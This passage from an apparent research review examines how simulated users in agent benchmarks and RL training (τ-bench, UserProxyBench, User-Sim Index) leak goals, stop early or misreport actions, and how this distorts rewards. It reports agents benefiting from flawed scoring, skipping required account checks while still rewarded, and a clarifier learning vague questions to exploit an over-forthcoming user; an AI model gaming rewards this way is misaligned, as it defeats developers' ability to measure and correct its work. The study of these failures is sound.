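If a developer can identify the spoiled attempt in a group of eight, the simplest fix is to remove it before computing the advantages. In the first example, the other seven attempts all have a reward of 1, so their advantages return to zero. In the example with confirmations, removing the attempts in which the user left early restores the careful agent's success rate to 90%, and training again favours asking for confirmation.

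Some spoiled attempts are easy to detect. J-tau discards a trial if the user model produces an empty message or a malformed tool call. Users in τ²-bench can also send a special stop signal when their brief doesn't cover a situation, and training software could discard those attempts. A user who says "yes, thanks" and leaves too soon gives no such sign, so detecting that error requires a judge who reads the conversation.

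A careless filter for user errors can do more harm than the errors themselves. The original τ-bench software retried any trial with an empty or malformed message and excluded it from the score if the problem persisted, whether the user or the agent had caused it. Yano and colleagues found that a small agent, Qwen3.5-4B, had ended 75 of 150 airline trials with an empty response. With these trials excluded, the agent scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted the agent's own faulty messages as failures, it scored 28.7%. They corrected the scoring for evaluation, but a filter with the same flaw in training would remove the penalty that teaches the agent to avoid empty responses.

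If the judge reads only failed attempts, as in J-tau, the filter can remove wrongly failed attempts but not wrongly passed ones. The one attempt in which Ivan gives away his condition would therefore keep its +2.65. Luo and colleagues' filter for ISE keeps only conversations that the simulated user declared complete, so it also lets through any in which the user was satisfied too easily.

Attempts in which the agent provoked the user's error are harder to classify. If the user ignored a clear instruction to wait, the agent shouldn't lose reward for it. But if the agent's message sounded final when it wasn't, a real customer might also have left, and discarding the attempt would keep the agent from learning to avoid such messages. The judge would have to decide whether a reasonable person could have made the same mistake, which is harder than checking whether the user broke its instructions.

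### Improving the user first

Improving the simulated user reduces the number of attempts that have to be discarded. In J-tau, the general guidelines tell the user when to end the conversation. When Yano and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, which played the user, these guidelines in English with an added instruction to speak Japanese, user-caused failures fell by about half or more with every agent they tested. GLM-5.2 evidently followed the guidelines less faithfully when they were written in Japanese.

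With GLM-5.2 as the agent, failures attributed to user errors fell from 36 to 12 of 342 attempts (10.5% to 3.5%). If these failures were independent, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one would fall from 59% to 25%. The agent also passed 305 attempts instead of 279. gpt-oss-120b did not improve overall, with 258 passes instead of 259, because the judge attributed more failures to the agent itself. That could still improve training, since a larger share of the zero rewards would reflect the agent's own mistakes.

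The choice of user model made a similar difference. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, critical user errors occurred in 23.9% of conversations when GLM-5.2 also played the user, compared with 50.0% for Qwen3.5 397B and 49.3% for Qwen3-235B. In SEATauBench, Qwen3-235B had critical errors in only about 22% of the English conversations. The language, agent and judge all differed, so a developer can't rely on a user model's error rate from another test. An audit is most informative if it uses the same agent, tasks and guidelines as the developer's training. It also needs repeating as the agent changes, since a later version may provoke errors that the first one didn't.

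## Leaked information that the reward does not register

Goal leakage hardly shows up in audits of critical errors, because a simulated customer who reveals too much too early usually doesn't change whether the task succeeds. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, counted every breach of the user's brief, whether or not it affected the reward, and found that leakage was the most common type.

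The experiment used 375 tasks from the τ-bench family: 114 in telecom, 114 in retail, 50 in airline and 97 in banking. GPT-5.5 was always the agent. Seven other models each played the user once per task, which gave 2,625 conversations.

### Scoring the user

For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for the user's behaviour, 2,141 in all. It worked from the private brief, the general rules for simulated users, the list of the user's tools, and a sample conversation that showed which situations could arise. Each criterion had to quote the instruction behind it, concern only the user, and be specific enough that a violation could be identified from a transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

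The criteria cover four families of faults:

- **premature disclosure**, such as volunteering facts or reciting the whole brief
- **lack of grounding**, such as inventing facts or reporting actions that the user hasn't taken
- **goal deviation**, such as leaving early or accepting an outcome that the brief rules out
- **missed information**, such as withholding an answer or skipping an action that the agent requested

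The disclosure criteria are based on an instruction that every simulated user received: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." A leak therefore breaks this instruction, whether or not a real customer would volunteer the same information.

The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the user meets every criterion that applies. If c_ij is 1 when the user meets criterion j in conversation i, and 0 otherwise, then

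f_i = c_i1 × c_i2 × … × c_im

UFS = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N) / N

This measure is strict. A user that breaks one of six criteria in each of ten conversations scores 0. A user that breaks all six in five conversations and none in the other five scores 0.5, despite committing three times as many breaches. The average task has 5.7 criteria, so even a user with a 97% chance of meeting each one would score only about 0.84 if the breaches were independent.

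The score also gives every breach equal weight. A conversation fails whether the customer mentions his phone number too early or abandons his goal.

### The same agent with seven users

The table gives the agent's reward and the user's fidelity as averages over the four domains, each with equal weight.

| Simulated user | Agent's mean reward | UFS | UFS in telecom | User's cost per conversation |
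|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | .796 | .864 | .711 | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | .737 | .845 | .781 | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .784 | .778 | .474 | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | .720 | .759 | .588 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .720 | .752 | .737 | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | .779 | .612 | .254 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .644 | .599 | .325 | $0.014 |

When only the user changed, the agent's mean reward ranged from .644 with GPT-5.4-mini to .796. The other six users gave rewards between .720 and .796, so GPT-5.4-mini accounts for half of the range. The choice of user mattered most in the shop, where the agent's success rate ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. In banking, the success rate stayed between 41% and 46% with every user, presumably because those tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the user.

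The simulated user broke its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations that were rewarded as successful. The published rates imply that about two-thirds of these conversations were in the telecom domain. The user broke its instructions in about 43% of telecom successes, compared with about 13% of successes in the other three domains combined.

Selecting successful conversations is therefore a poor way to filter out user errors. By the same calculation, about 27% of all conversations contained a breach, and keeping only the successful ones would lower that share by two or three percentage points.

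### John Smith introduces himself

In one telecom task, Qwen3.6 35B plays John Smith, the customer with the faulty phone. Its opening message includes "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent hasn't asked who he is yet. It then solves the problem and gets a reward of 1.

When GPT-4.1 played John Smith for Barres and colleagues, it mostly followed the rule. It identified itself only after the agent asked for a phone number, a customer ID, or a name and date of birth. But it gave both the name and the phone number when the phone number would have been enough, which a strict judge might count as a leak.

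Small breaches of this kind may explain why average fidelity was only .55 in telecom, compared with between .78 and .82 in the other domains, even though telecom had the fewest user errors in the τ²-bench audit. The auditors may have seen nothing wrong with a caller who introduces himself. The telecom briefs are also short, so they contain little else that the simulated user could leak.

The final reward can also miss a different fault, false reports by the user. In another telecom conversation, Gemma 26B, playing the user, told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode and, a moment later, that it had waited a bit. It had not called the function that turns the mode off, and the phone still showed airplane mode as on. The agent received a reward of 1 anyway. The reward depends only on the phone's final state, so the user presumably turned airplane mode off later.

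A leak shortens the agent's work, while a false report can lengthen it by making the agent look for a second fault that may not exist. A false report can also make the agent stop too soon. Gemma 26B once said that a picture message had gone through when the last check on the phone had failed, and an agent that believes such a report will leave the phone broken.

### Common but seldom decisive

Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success rate in conversations with and without a given fault, separately for each combination of user model and domain. They included a combination only if it had at least five conversations with the fault and at least five without it.

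| Fault | Cases | Average difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goal deviation | 134 | −51.5 points |
| Premature disclosure | 480 | −4.3 points |

For premature disclosure, the median difference was +3.3 points, so in at least half of the combinations the agent did slightly better when the user leaked information. A few large drops pulled the average below zero.

When a customer leaks information, the database or the phone usually still ends up in the correct state, because the information is true and the agent would probably have obtained it anyway. The final state tends to be wrong when a customer deviates from the goal by asking for or accepting the wrong thing, or by leaving.

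Jain and Sandhu did not plant any leaks, so the figures are only associations. A user may leak more in tasks that are easier or harder for the agent. The individual comparisons are noisy too. When one side has five conversations, a single result changes its success rate by 20 percentage points.

A leak also could not raise the reward much in telecom, because GPT-5.5 already succeeded in 83% to 97% of conversations there. A weaker agent that often forgets to ask a necessary question could gain more from a leak, so the near-zero difference found with GPT-5.5 may not hold for an agent early in training.

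The telecom results show how much the reward can miss. The agent solved 108 of the 114 tasks whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the user, but Sonnet kept to its brief in only 54 of those conversations and GPT-4.1-mini in 84.

A user's tendency to leak also doesn't predict its other faults. Across the seven users, the correlation between fidelity on the disclosure criteria and fidelity on all the others was .071. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6 35B rose from sixth place to third, and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. A developer who sees only the combined score can't tell a user that leaks information from one that makes up what its phone is doing.

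### Less work for the same reward

In successful conversations, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user leaked information. The difference was in the same direction for all seven users.

A leak can save the agent tool calls as well as questions. If a shop customer volunteers an order number, the agent doesn't have to search for the item, which might otherwise mean opening the customer's orders one by one.

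Some of the skipped work may be required. The shop's policy requires the agent to look up the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. An agent that just accepts the ID breaks this rule, but the database check still returns 1. Jain and Sandhu did not count how often this happened.

More faithful users also had longer conversations. Over the 374 tasks that all seven users completed, the correlation between a user's fidelity score and the agent's average number of turns was .955. The agent's reward correlated less strongly with the number of turns (.594). The number of turns varied by 26% between users, and the number of questions by 25%. With only seven users, these correlations are rough, but they fit the idea that users who wait for questions make the agent do more of the task.

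The figure of 1.06 tool calls is harder to interpret as an effect of leakage. Jain and Sandhu found it with each user model, but they don't report how the same task compares with and without a leak. Tasks differ a lot in length. In telecom, restoring a lost signal takes 2.3 actions on average, while getting picture messages to work takes 6.0. If users leak more often in the short tasks, part of the difference comes from task length.

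### What training would reinforce

Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent, so the effect of leakage on training is inferred from how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose John Smith is abroad and the agent has to switch on roaming for his phone. His account has three lines, so the agent needs to know which one has the problem.

If John waits for the agent's questions, the agent asks for the number in two of four attempts and succeeds. In the other two, it picks the wrong line without asking. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the group-relative advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the agent learns to ask.

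Now suppose John volunteers his number in one of the two attempts in which the agent would have guessed. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. The conversation in which John volunteered his number now gets as much credit as the two in which the agent asked. If John volunteers his number in both of those attempts, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. The agent then learns nothing from the group, although it would have guessed wrong twice if John had not volunteered his number.

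| What John does in the two attempts without a question | Average advantage when the agent asks | Average advantage when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Never volunteers his number | +1 | −1 |
| Volunteers it once | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Volunteers it twice | 0 | 0 |

*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives every turn of a rollout the same advantage, so in the shortened conversation the agent's decision to go straight to the account is reinforced as much as the correct repair.

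This need not teach a bad habit. The agent reads John's message before it decides what to do, so it could learn to skip the question only when the customer has already answered it, which is the right behavior. The greater risk is that the agent gets too little practice with customers who withhold information. Qwen3.6 35B broke its brief in 85 of 114 telecom conversations. If most of those breaches were leaks, an agent trained with this user would seldom meet such customers, and it might skip the question with them too.

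Some versions of the algorithm reinforce short successful attempts more strongly than long ones. The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length. If the agent writes 400 tokens in the shortened conversation and 500 in the full one, each token in the shortened conversation counts 25% more. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) concludes that this division leads models to favour shorter correct answers.

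How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the effect minor in GRPO, where the pushes from successes and failures roughly balance, and stronger in the GSPO variant. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another variant, DAPO, which divides by the total length of all attempts in the group, so each token counts equally whether its attempt is short or long. These three works study single answers, and the effect may differ in conversations with a user.

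Some evidence contradicts the assumption that agents learn more from users who tell them less. Bao and colleagues trained agents on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and replaced a share of the user's sentences with the word "inaudible". A 4-billion-parameter agent trained on complete messages solved 53.9% of tasks when it could read everything and 41.2% when it lost 40% of the sentences. A second agent, which lost 40% of the sentences throughout training, solved 47.1% with complete messages and 39.2% with the same loss, so practice with missing information gave it no advantage in that condition.

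That experiment doesn't test leakage directly, because the simulated user acted as if it had given the missing details, and even the complete messages came from a user that was supposed to wait for questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives a contrary example, in which an agent learned a bad habit from an over-cooperative user.

### Experiments that change disclosure on purpose

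Researchers can more easily tell whether a leak changes an agent's score if they control the leak. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with companion agents, chatbots that people talk to for emotional support. Its simulated user has a list of things it might reveal, from plain facts to feelings to deep vulnerabilities. Each item has a condition, and some come up only after the agent has accurately reflected what the user feels. If the agent lectures, the user withdraws a step.

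Liu and colleagues trained one user model with these conditions and another without them, and tested 12 agents with each. Removing the conditions changed the agents' ranking more than a repeat run with the original user did, but it did not detectably change their scores. When the researchers instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, the ranking hardly changed, but every agent's score rose.

This adds to the findings of UserProxyBench, which had only one agent and so couldn't show whether leakage favours some agents over others. But the setting is quite different, because a language model scored the companion agents on the quality of their conversation, and there was no database to compare with a correct outcome.

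Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted leaks to test whether existing quality measures detect them. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games, and had GPT-5.6-terra replay each user from a profile. In the altered replays, the simulated user's opening messages included requirements that would otherwise have emerged later in the session.

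One of the paper's own measures compares how often simulated and real users do certain things, such as reporting a bug or adding a subtask. It scored the unaltered users higher in all 200 random samples of 100 sessions each. The results were much weaker for single conversations. The best measure from each of four sets of tests scored the unaltered replay higher only 53% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%.

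Leaks were also hard to detect when few conversations contained them. When 10% of the conversations in a sample had planted leaks, the best measures reached an AUROC of 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a clean sample scores higher than an altered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A developer can use general measures like these to find out whether a user model leaks habitually, but not to reliably pick out the one leaky attempt in a training group. Criteria written for each task may do better, though Jain and Sandhu did not test theirs on planted leaks.

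### How reliable are the grades?

The grading in UserProxyBench depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote and applied the criteria. If it misread a brief, it could write a mistaken criterion and then grade by it. The review by GPT-5.6 Sol reduces this risk for the criteria but not for the grades. One of the two researchers read ten tasks from start to finish and checked 50 further criteria and judgments. These checks led to two changes in the procedure, but nobody repeated them independently.

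For telecom, Jain and Sandhu could also check the grades without a language model. The correct solution specifies which phone settings the user must change, and the log records which ones the user changed. In 54 of 658 conversations, the user missed a necessary action. Claude had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of these. In 20, it had passed the user on a criterion directly relevant to the missed action.

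That is a high rate of missed errors if the user was to blame in all 23 conversations. But users are allowed to act only when the agent asks them to, and in some of these conversations the agent may never have asked. Counting all missed actions as breaches would lower the telecom scores by 0.9 to 7 points and leave the order of the users unchanged. The check can't detect leakage, because a log of phone settings doesn't record what the user said too early.

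Small differences between users may also be chance, since each user played each task only once. Gemini 3.5 Flash is 1.9 points ahead of Gemma 31B when the domains are averaged, but it kept to its brief in only three more conversations, 318 compared with 315. The models also ran with different settings. GPT-5.4-mini reasoned at high effort and still came last, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended reasoning because the software didn't pass the setting on.

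The scores may not carry over to another agent either. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* kept the user model and its tasks fixed and changed only how the agent worded its replies. When the agent named only the task that had succeeded or failed, the user carried out its brief correctly in 62.8% of cases. When the agent also repeated the details of each attempt, the figure rose to 92.8%, apparently because the user no longer had to remember what it had tried. The test measured how well the user kept track of a long goal, but an agent's wording could also affect leakage, since "Can you tell me more?" invites a longer answer than a request for a zip code.

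### Fidelity and price

The simulated user accounts for a considerable part of the cost of training. In 2025, Barres and colleagues ran τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 playing both sides, and paid $0.086 per task for the agent and $0.059 for the user. Some developers therefore choose a cheaper model for the user. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents in long conversations, uses the open model Qwen3-32B as its user because it balances quality and serving cost.

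Jain and Sandhu propose a simple rule: decide on the lowest acceptable fidelity score q, then take the cheapest user that reaches it.

U*(q) = the user U with the lowest cost C(U) among those with UFS(U) ≥ q

The right choice of user is GPT-4.1-mini if q is .75, Gemma 31B if q is .84, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which costs 3.2 times as much as Gemma 31B, if q is .86. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 35B and GPT-5.4-mini are never the right choice, because for each of them another model is both cheaper and more faithful.

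One training pass through 1,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each requires 64,000 conversations. The user's side costs about $1,100 with Gemma 31B, $3,600 with Gemini, and almost $12,000 with Sonnet. Faithful users are also inherently somewhat expensive, because the user model has to process the conversation again before each message, and a user who waits for questions makes the conversation longer.

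The rule doesn't account for how often the agent succeeds. GPT-5.5 solved 101 of the 114 shop tasks with Gemini as the user but only 87 with Gemma 31B, although the two users' fidelity scores in the shop were fairly close (.929 and .886). Chance may explain part of the gap, but Gemma may also have obstructed the agent in ways the criteria don't cover. In that case, a developer would have to spend some of the savings on extra training attempts.

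The average over four domains can also lead a developer to choose the wrong user model. In telecom, where most of the breaches in successful conversations occurred, Gemma 31B was the most faithful user, and GPT-4.1-mini ranked above Gemini at about a ninth of the price. In the shop and airline domains, GPT-4.1-mini ranked only fifth of the seven. A developer training an agent for phone support would do better to apply the rule to the telecom scores alone, and to the disclosure criteria in particular if the agent should learn to ask questions.

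## Simulated users compared with people on the same tasks

Jain and Sandhu graded simulated users against written instructions. Nobody played John Smith in person, so their results can't show whether his unprompted phone number is a fault or what most callers would do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports the first run of the full τ-bench procedure with people in the simulated user's place. (The "Sim2Real gap" is a term from robotics for the difference between a simulation and the real world.)

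The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States. Each read a customer's brief, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and typed a stop command when the task seemed finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 shop and airline tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

The researchers kept a conversation only if a language model judged that the participant had followed the brief, avoided making up facts and answered a survey carefully. In a sample of 51 that one researcher labelled by hand, 11 failed. The human figures therefore describe only people who kept to their briefs reasonably well.

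### The User-Sim Index

For each behaviour, the researchers compared the simulator's value M with the human value H:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o changed its strategy in 19.1% of its messages and people did so in 8.4% of theirs, which gives a similarity score of 61. This score doesn't show whether the simulator does something more or less often than people do.

The average similarities for four groups of behaviours (D1 to D4) go into the User-Sim Index (USI), along with two other scores:

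USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, calculated within bands of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's survey ratings.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
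| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information pattern (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 93.1 | 87.8 | 79.4 |
| Ratings of the agent (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| USI | 92.9 | 76.0 | 69.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the simulators, at 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with each other (92.7 in another of the paper's tables), which is a practical ceiling for simulators.

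About two-thirds of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from its style and its ratings of the agent. Information pattern and reaction to errors, which are closest to the faults discussed here, account for only about a sixth. A developer can't tell from the index alone whether a simulated user leaks its goal.

### How much people volunteer

The information score combines four measures: words per message, words in the opening message, the share of the user's words that fall in the first two messages, and the number per message of identifier-like strings, such as email addresses and order numbers. People gave 2.6 of these strings per message and UserLM-8b gave 4.8, so people also supply plenty of details. None of the four measures records whether the agent had asked for them.

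The share of a user's words that appear in the first two messages also depends on how many messages the user writes. If all messages are equally long, the share is 67% for a user who writes three messages and 25% for one who writes eight, even if both only answer questions.

The researchers conclude that simulators reveal too much at the start, but the figure they cite is for UserLM-8b, which had the second-lowest information score of the 31 models. The example they print of a person and GPT-4o shows less difference in disclosure than this conclusion suggests. Both customers open by asking to return an air purifier, and both give a name and zip code when the agent asks. GPT-4o does so in full sentences and adds that it doesn't remember the order ID. The person writes "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent at first fails to find the account. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had fewer than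 three words, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

Leakage is clearer in sessions where people worked on their own projects. Zhou and colleagues describe one in which the user wanted a house-hunting app for Kenya. The real user chose the name and asked for a backend in the third message, and brought up hosting later. In the replay, the agent asked only which platform to build for, and the simulated user gave the name, the programming tools and the hosting plan in one reply.

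The simulated user could do this because its profile came from the whole session. The real user may not have chosen a name yet when the conversation began. People reveal a goal gradually partly because they are still working it out, whereas a simulated user has the full goal from the start and has to withhold it.

### Mistakes, roles and endings

When the agent makes a mistake, people are blunter than simulators. In one airline task, the agent retrieves a reservation that doesn't match the trip. The person answers "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologizes, asks for help finding the right one, and tells the agent to add three bags to the reservation it has found.

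The score for reaction to errors counts emotional words, accusations and changes of strategy. People made more accusations than any simulator but changed strategy in fewer messages than GPT-4o (8.4% against 19.1%). However, the score covers all messages, not only those that follow an error. It also counts the word "instead" as a change of strategy, even in an ordinary request such as one participant's to exchange a luggage set for the same one "just in red instead".

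Some simulators also took on the agent's role. UserLM-8b, which resisted answering its own quiz questions, opened some conversations by introducing itself as a customer service agent. In the project sessions, simulated users drifted from their role by giving technical help. A real user with a faulty game overlay complained that it was "just like not updating". The simulated version named the faulty calls in the code and told the agent how to fix them. GPT-5.6-terra, playing the user, sent messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did.

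In 70.6% of the τ-bench conversations that scored 0, the human participant said in a survey that the agent had succeeded. Some of these agents may have found a valid solution that the database check didn't accept. In other cases, the participant was probably satisfied with a wrong order. A simulated user who approves incomplete work, as in the trading tasks of FINCosmos, may therefore be quite realistic, though the τ-bench researchers did not measure whether people ended conversations at the right time.

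### Do simulated users make the task easier?

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, and the researchers say simulators create an "easy mode". The rate was lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate people. The researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following rather than realism, which is plausible given those models' low scores on the index.

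In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent and first changed only the model that played the user in the 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a range of almost nine points.

To compare simulated users with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the user and grouped the tasks by number of successes. They then gave three tasks from each of the six groups, from no successes to five, to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with US participants, the simulated user understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent never succeeded on the three hardest tasks with the simulated user, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time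 with US participants. On the three tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with US participants.

The first of these results conflicts with the idea of an easy mode, but the way the tasks were selected probably explains part of it. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it in all five runs. If a researcher picks tasks because the agent failed them every time, the agent will do better on some of them in any later test, even with the same simulated user. Selection can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, since chance alone would be as likely to raise that figure, but the drop is based on only three tasks.

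The two studies agree on average. Over the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulated user and 45.2% with Americans. The 50% results from choosing equal numbers of tasks at each level, but further runs with slightly different user prompts gave 46.7% to 55.6%, all higher than with people.

The difference in agent success between simulated users and people depends on which people take part. With white Americans who spoke Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, about the same as with the simulated user. With Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time. A simulator can therefore give an average success rate that is roughly correct for one group but much too high for another.

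People also caused more of the failures than simulated users did. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, and attribute the difference to people's misunderstandings and partial compliance. They don't report how often people left too early. Their study also provides little evidence about leakage of personal details, because every brief told the customer to begin by giving an email address.

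### Should a simulated user wait to be asked?

Seshadri and colleagues told their participants not to make anything up and otherwise to talk as they normally would, so participants were free to volunteer details such as a phone number. Simulated users are usually instructed to wait before giving such details, and one that volunteers them fails the whole conversation under the User Fidelity Score. Following its instructions exactly can therefore make a simulated user unlike a person.

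The main argument for fidelity is that a simulated user who departs from the brief can make the reward wrong. A rule that the user wait to be asked also gives the agent more practice at asking questions than ordinary customers would, which a developer may want. Fidelity is easier to check than realism, because a judge needs only the brief and the transcript. Checking realism requires new data from people for each kind of task, and the dialect results show that the outcome depends on which people the developer recruits.

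The argument for realistic simulated users is that the agent will eventually serve people. Suppose the agent misunderstands terse replies like "Daiki Johnson 80273" half the time. Two simulated users both follow their brief, but one writes full sentences and the other is terse. Four attempts with the first user might get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the agent learns nothing because the rewards are identical. With the terse user, the rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and training reinforces whatever the agent did to understand the reply.

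The people in both τ-bench studies were also playing customers, so comparing simulated users with them is an imperfect test of realism. They had no air purifier to return and no money at stake, and they could read the customer's details off the screen. They may be more patient or less careful than real customers.

Some leaks are both unfaithful and unrealistic. Mei Davis's fallback, to take whichever of her two requests saves her more, matters only because the shop won't do both. A real customer who doesn't know that rule has little reason to reveal a fallback early. Faithfulness and realism conflict mainly over names, phone numbers and order numbers, which many callers would offer unasked.

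When training uses a fixed reward, the simulated user's fidelity to its brief should take priority over realism, because realistic behaviour can't correct a wrong reward. But the developer can make the brief itself more realistic. If people often give their order number in the first message, the developer can instruct the simulated user to do so in some briefs and to wait in others, so that it follows its instructions in both cases.

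### Planting faults to test the measures

A developer who has chosen a standard also needs a measure that detects departures from it. Zhou and colleagues tested such measures by adding ten faults to simulated users, including the front-loaded requirements described earlier. To create premature stopping, they ended the conversation after about half as many messages as the real user had sent. To create role drift, they told the simulated user to act as a "co-debugger" who diagnoses problems and proposes fixes. Each faulty conversation had a control based on the same real session, with the same agent but no fault.

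Zhou and colleagues compared their own set of measures with sets adapted from *SimulatorArena*, *VISTA* and *SWE-Together*. A set counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures gave the faulty conversations reliably lower scores. Their own set detected all ten faults, the sets from *SimulatorArena* and *SWE-Together* detected six each, and the set from *VISTA* detected five. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the measures that detected them all.

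The table shows how often each set's best measure scored an individual control above its faulty counterpart, where 50% is chance.

| Planted fault | Zhou and colleagues | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-debugger | 68% | 56% | 59% | 57% |
| Front-loading | 53% | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Premature stopping | 56% | 51% | 42% | 71% |
| Approving broken work | 63% | 53% | 41% | 51% |

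SWE-Together's set of measures was the best at detecting premature stopping. Its coverage measure scored the controls higher than the conversations that stopped too early in every random sample of 100 sessions. VISTA's measures tended to score the conversations that stopped too early higher.

Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulated users as a group resemble real ones, but these measures did not detect premature stopping. Their normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people did, so ending the conversations early made them look more human. A developer who selected simulated users by resemblance alone could end up preferring those that leave before the work is done. Among the study's measures, the one that did detect premature stopping checks whether each simulated user maintains the requirements of the person it represents.

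They also tested the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index as a filter. When half the conversations had the planted fault, its AUROC was 0.56 for front-loading and 0.44 for premature stopping, which is little better than guessing for the first and slightly worse for the second. The index's designers meant it for any interactive test but had tried it only on customer service tasks, which may partly explain the poor result on long software projects.

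None of the measures would make a good filter for training data. Zhou and colleagues pooled five faults that affect individual conversations, including the co-debugger and a changed goal, and looked for a threshold that would let through only 5% of the faulty conversations. With the best measure, that threshold also rejected 90% of the controls.

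## An agent that learned to ask vague questions because the user gave everything away

None of these measures reliably identifies leaky conversations, so a developer has to prevent leaks or accept their effect on what the agent learns. Leaks seldom change a reward that depends only on the final database. But *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a reward that depends on how much the user reveals, and it reports that an overly forthcoming user spoiled the first training runs.

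They used τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and split the agent into two models. One calls the tools. The other, a much smaller model called the clarifier, reads the conversation after each tool call and either does nothing or asks the customer a question. They trained only the clarifier.

### A reward for information

The clarifier's reward measures how much easier the customer's true goal becomes to predict after a question and its answer. It doesn't depend on whether the task succeeds.

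The researchers first rewrite the private brief as a plain statement without the customer's personality. In one example, Olivia Lopez wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. The clarifier then reads this statement one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the conversation and the part of the statement it has already read. The reward is the rise in the average log-probability per token:

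R = (1/L) Σ log P(g_j | x, Q, A, g_1 … g_{j−1}) − (1/L) Σ log P(g_j | x, g_1 … g_{j−1})

Here g_1 to g_L are the tokens of the goal, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. If the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is 0.

In Olivia's case, the average starts at −3.26. Asking her to confirm that she still wants the grey sneakers lowers it to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay raises it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. If these are natural logarithms, the payment question raises the typical probability of a correct token from 3.8% to 7.3%.

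Olivia's answer about payment also repeats the size, colour and material of her old shoes, so the gift card may not account for the whole gain. The formula can't separate the two, because any part of the goal that appears in the answer counts, whether or not the question asked for it. The researchers also use Bayes' theorem to show that, before the division by L, the reward equals

log [ P(A | goal, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x) ]

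The reward is therefore high for an answer that is likely from this customer but unlikely from customers in general, such as a gift card number that the customer volunteers.

### Why the vague question wins

As an invented example, suppose the average log-probability of the goal starts at −2.0. A precise question about payment raises it to −1.4, for a reward of 0.6. A vague question, such as whether there is anything to add, prompts a leaky user to reveal several details at once, which raises the average to −0.8, for a reward of 1.2. A strict user reveals nothing in response to the vague question, so the reward is 0.

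If the clarifier tries each kind of question twice at the same point in the conversation, the group-relative advantages are:

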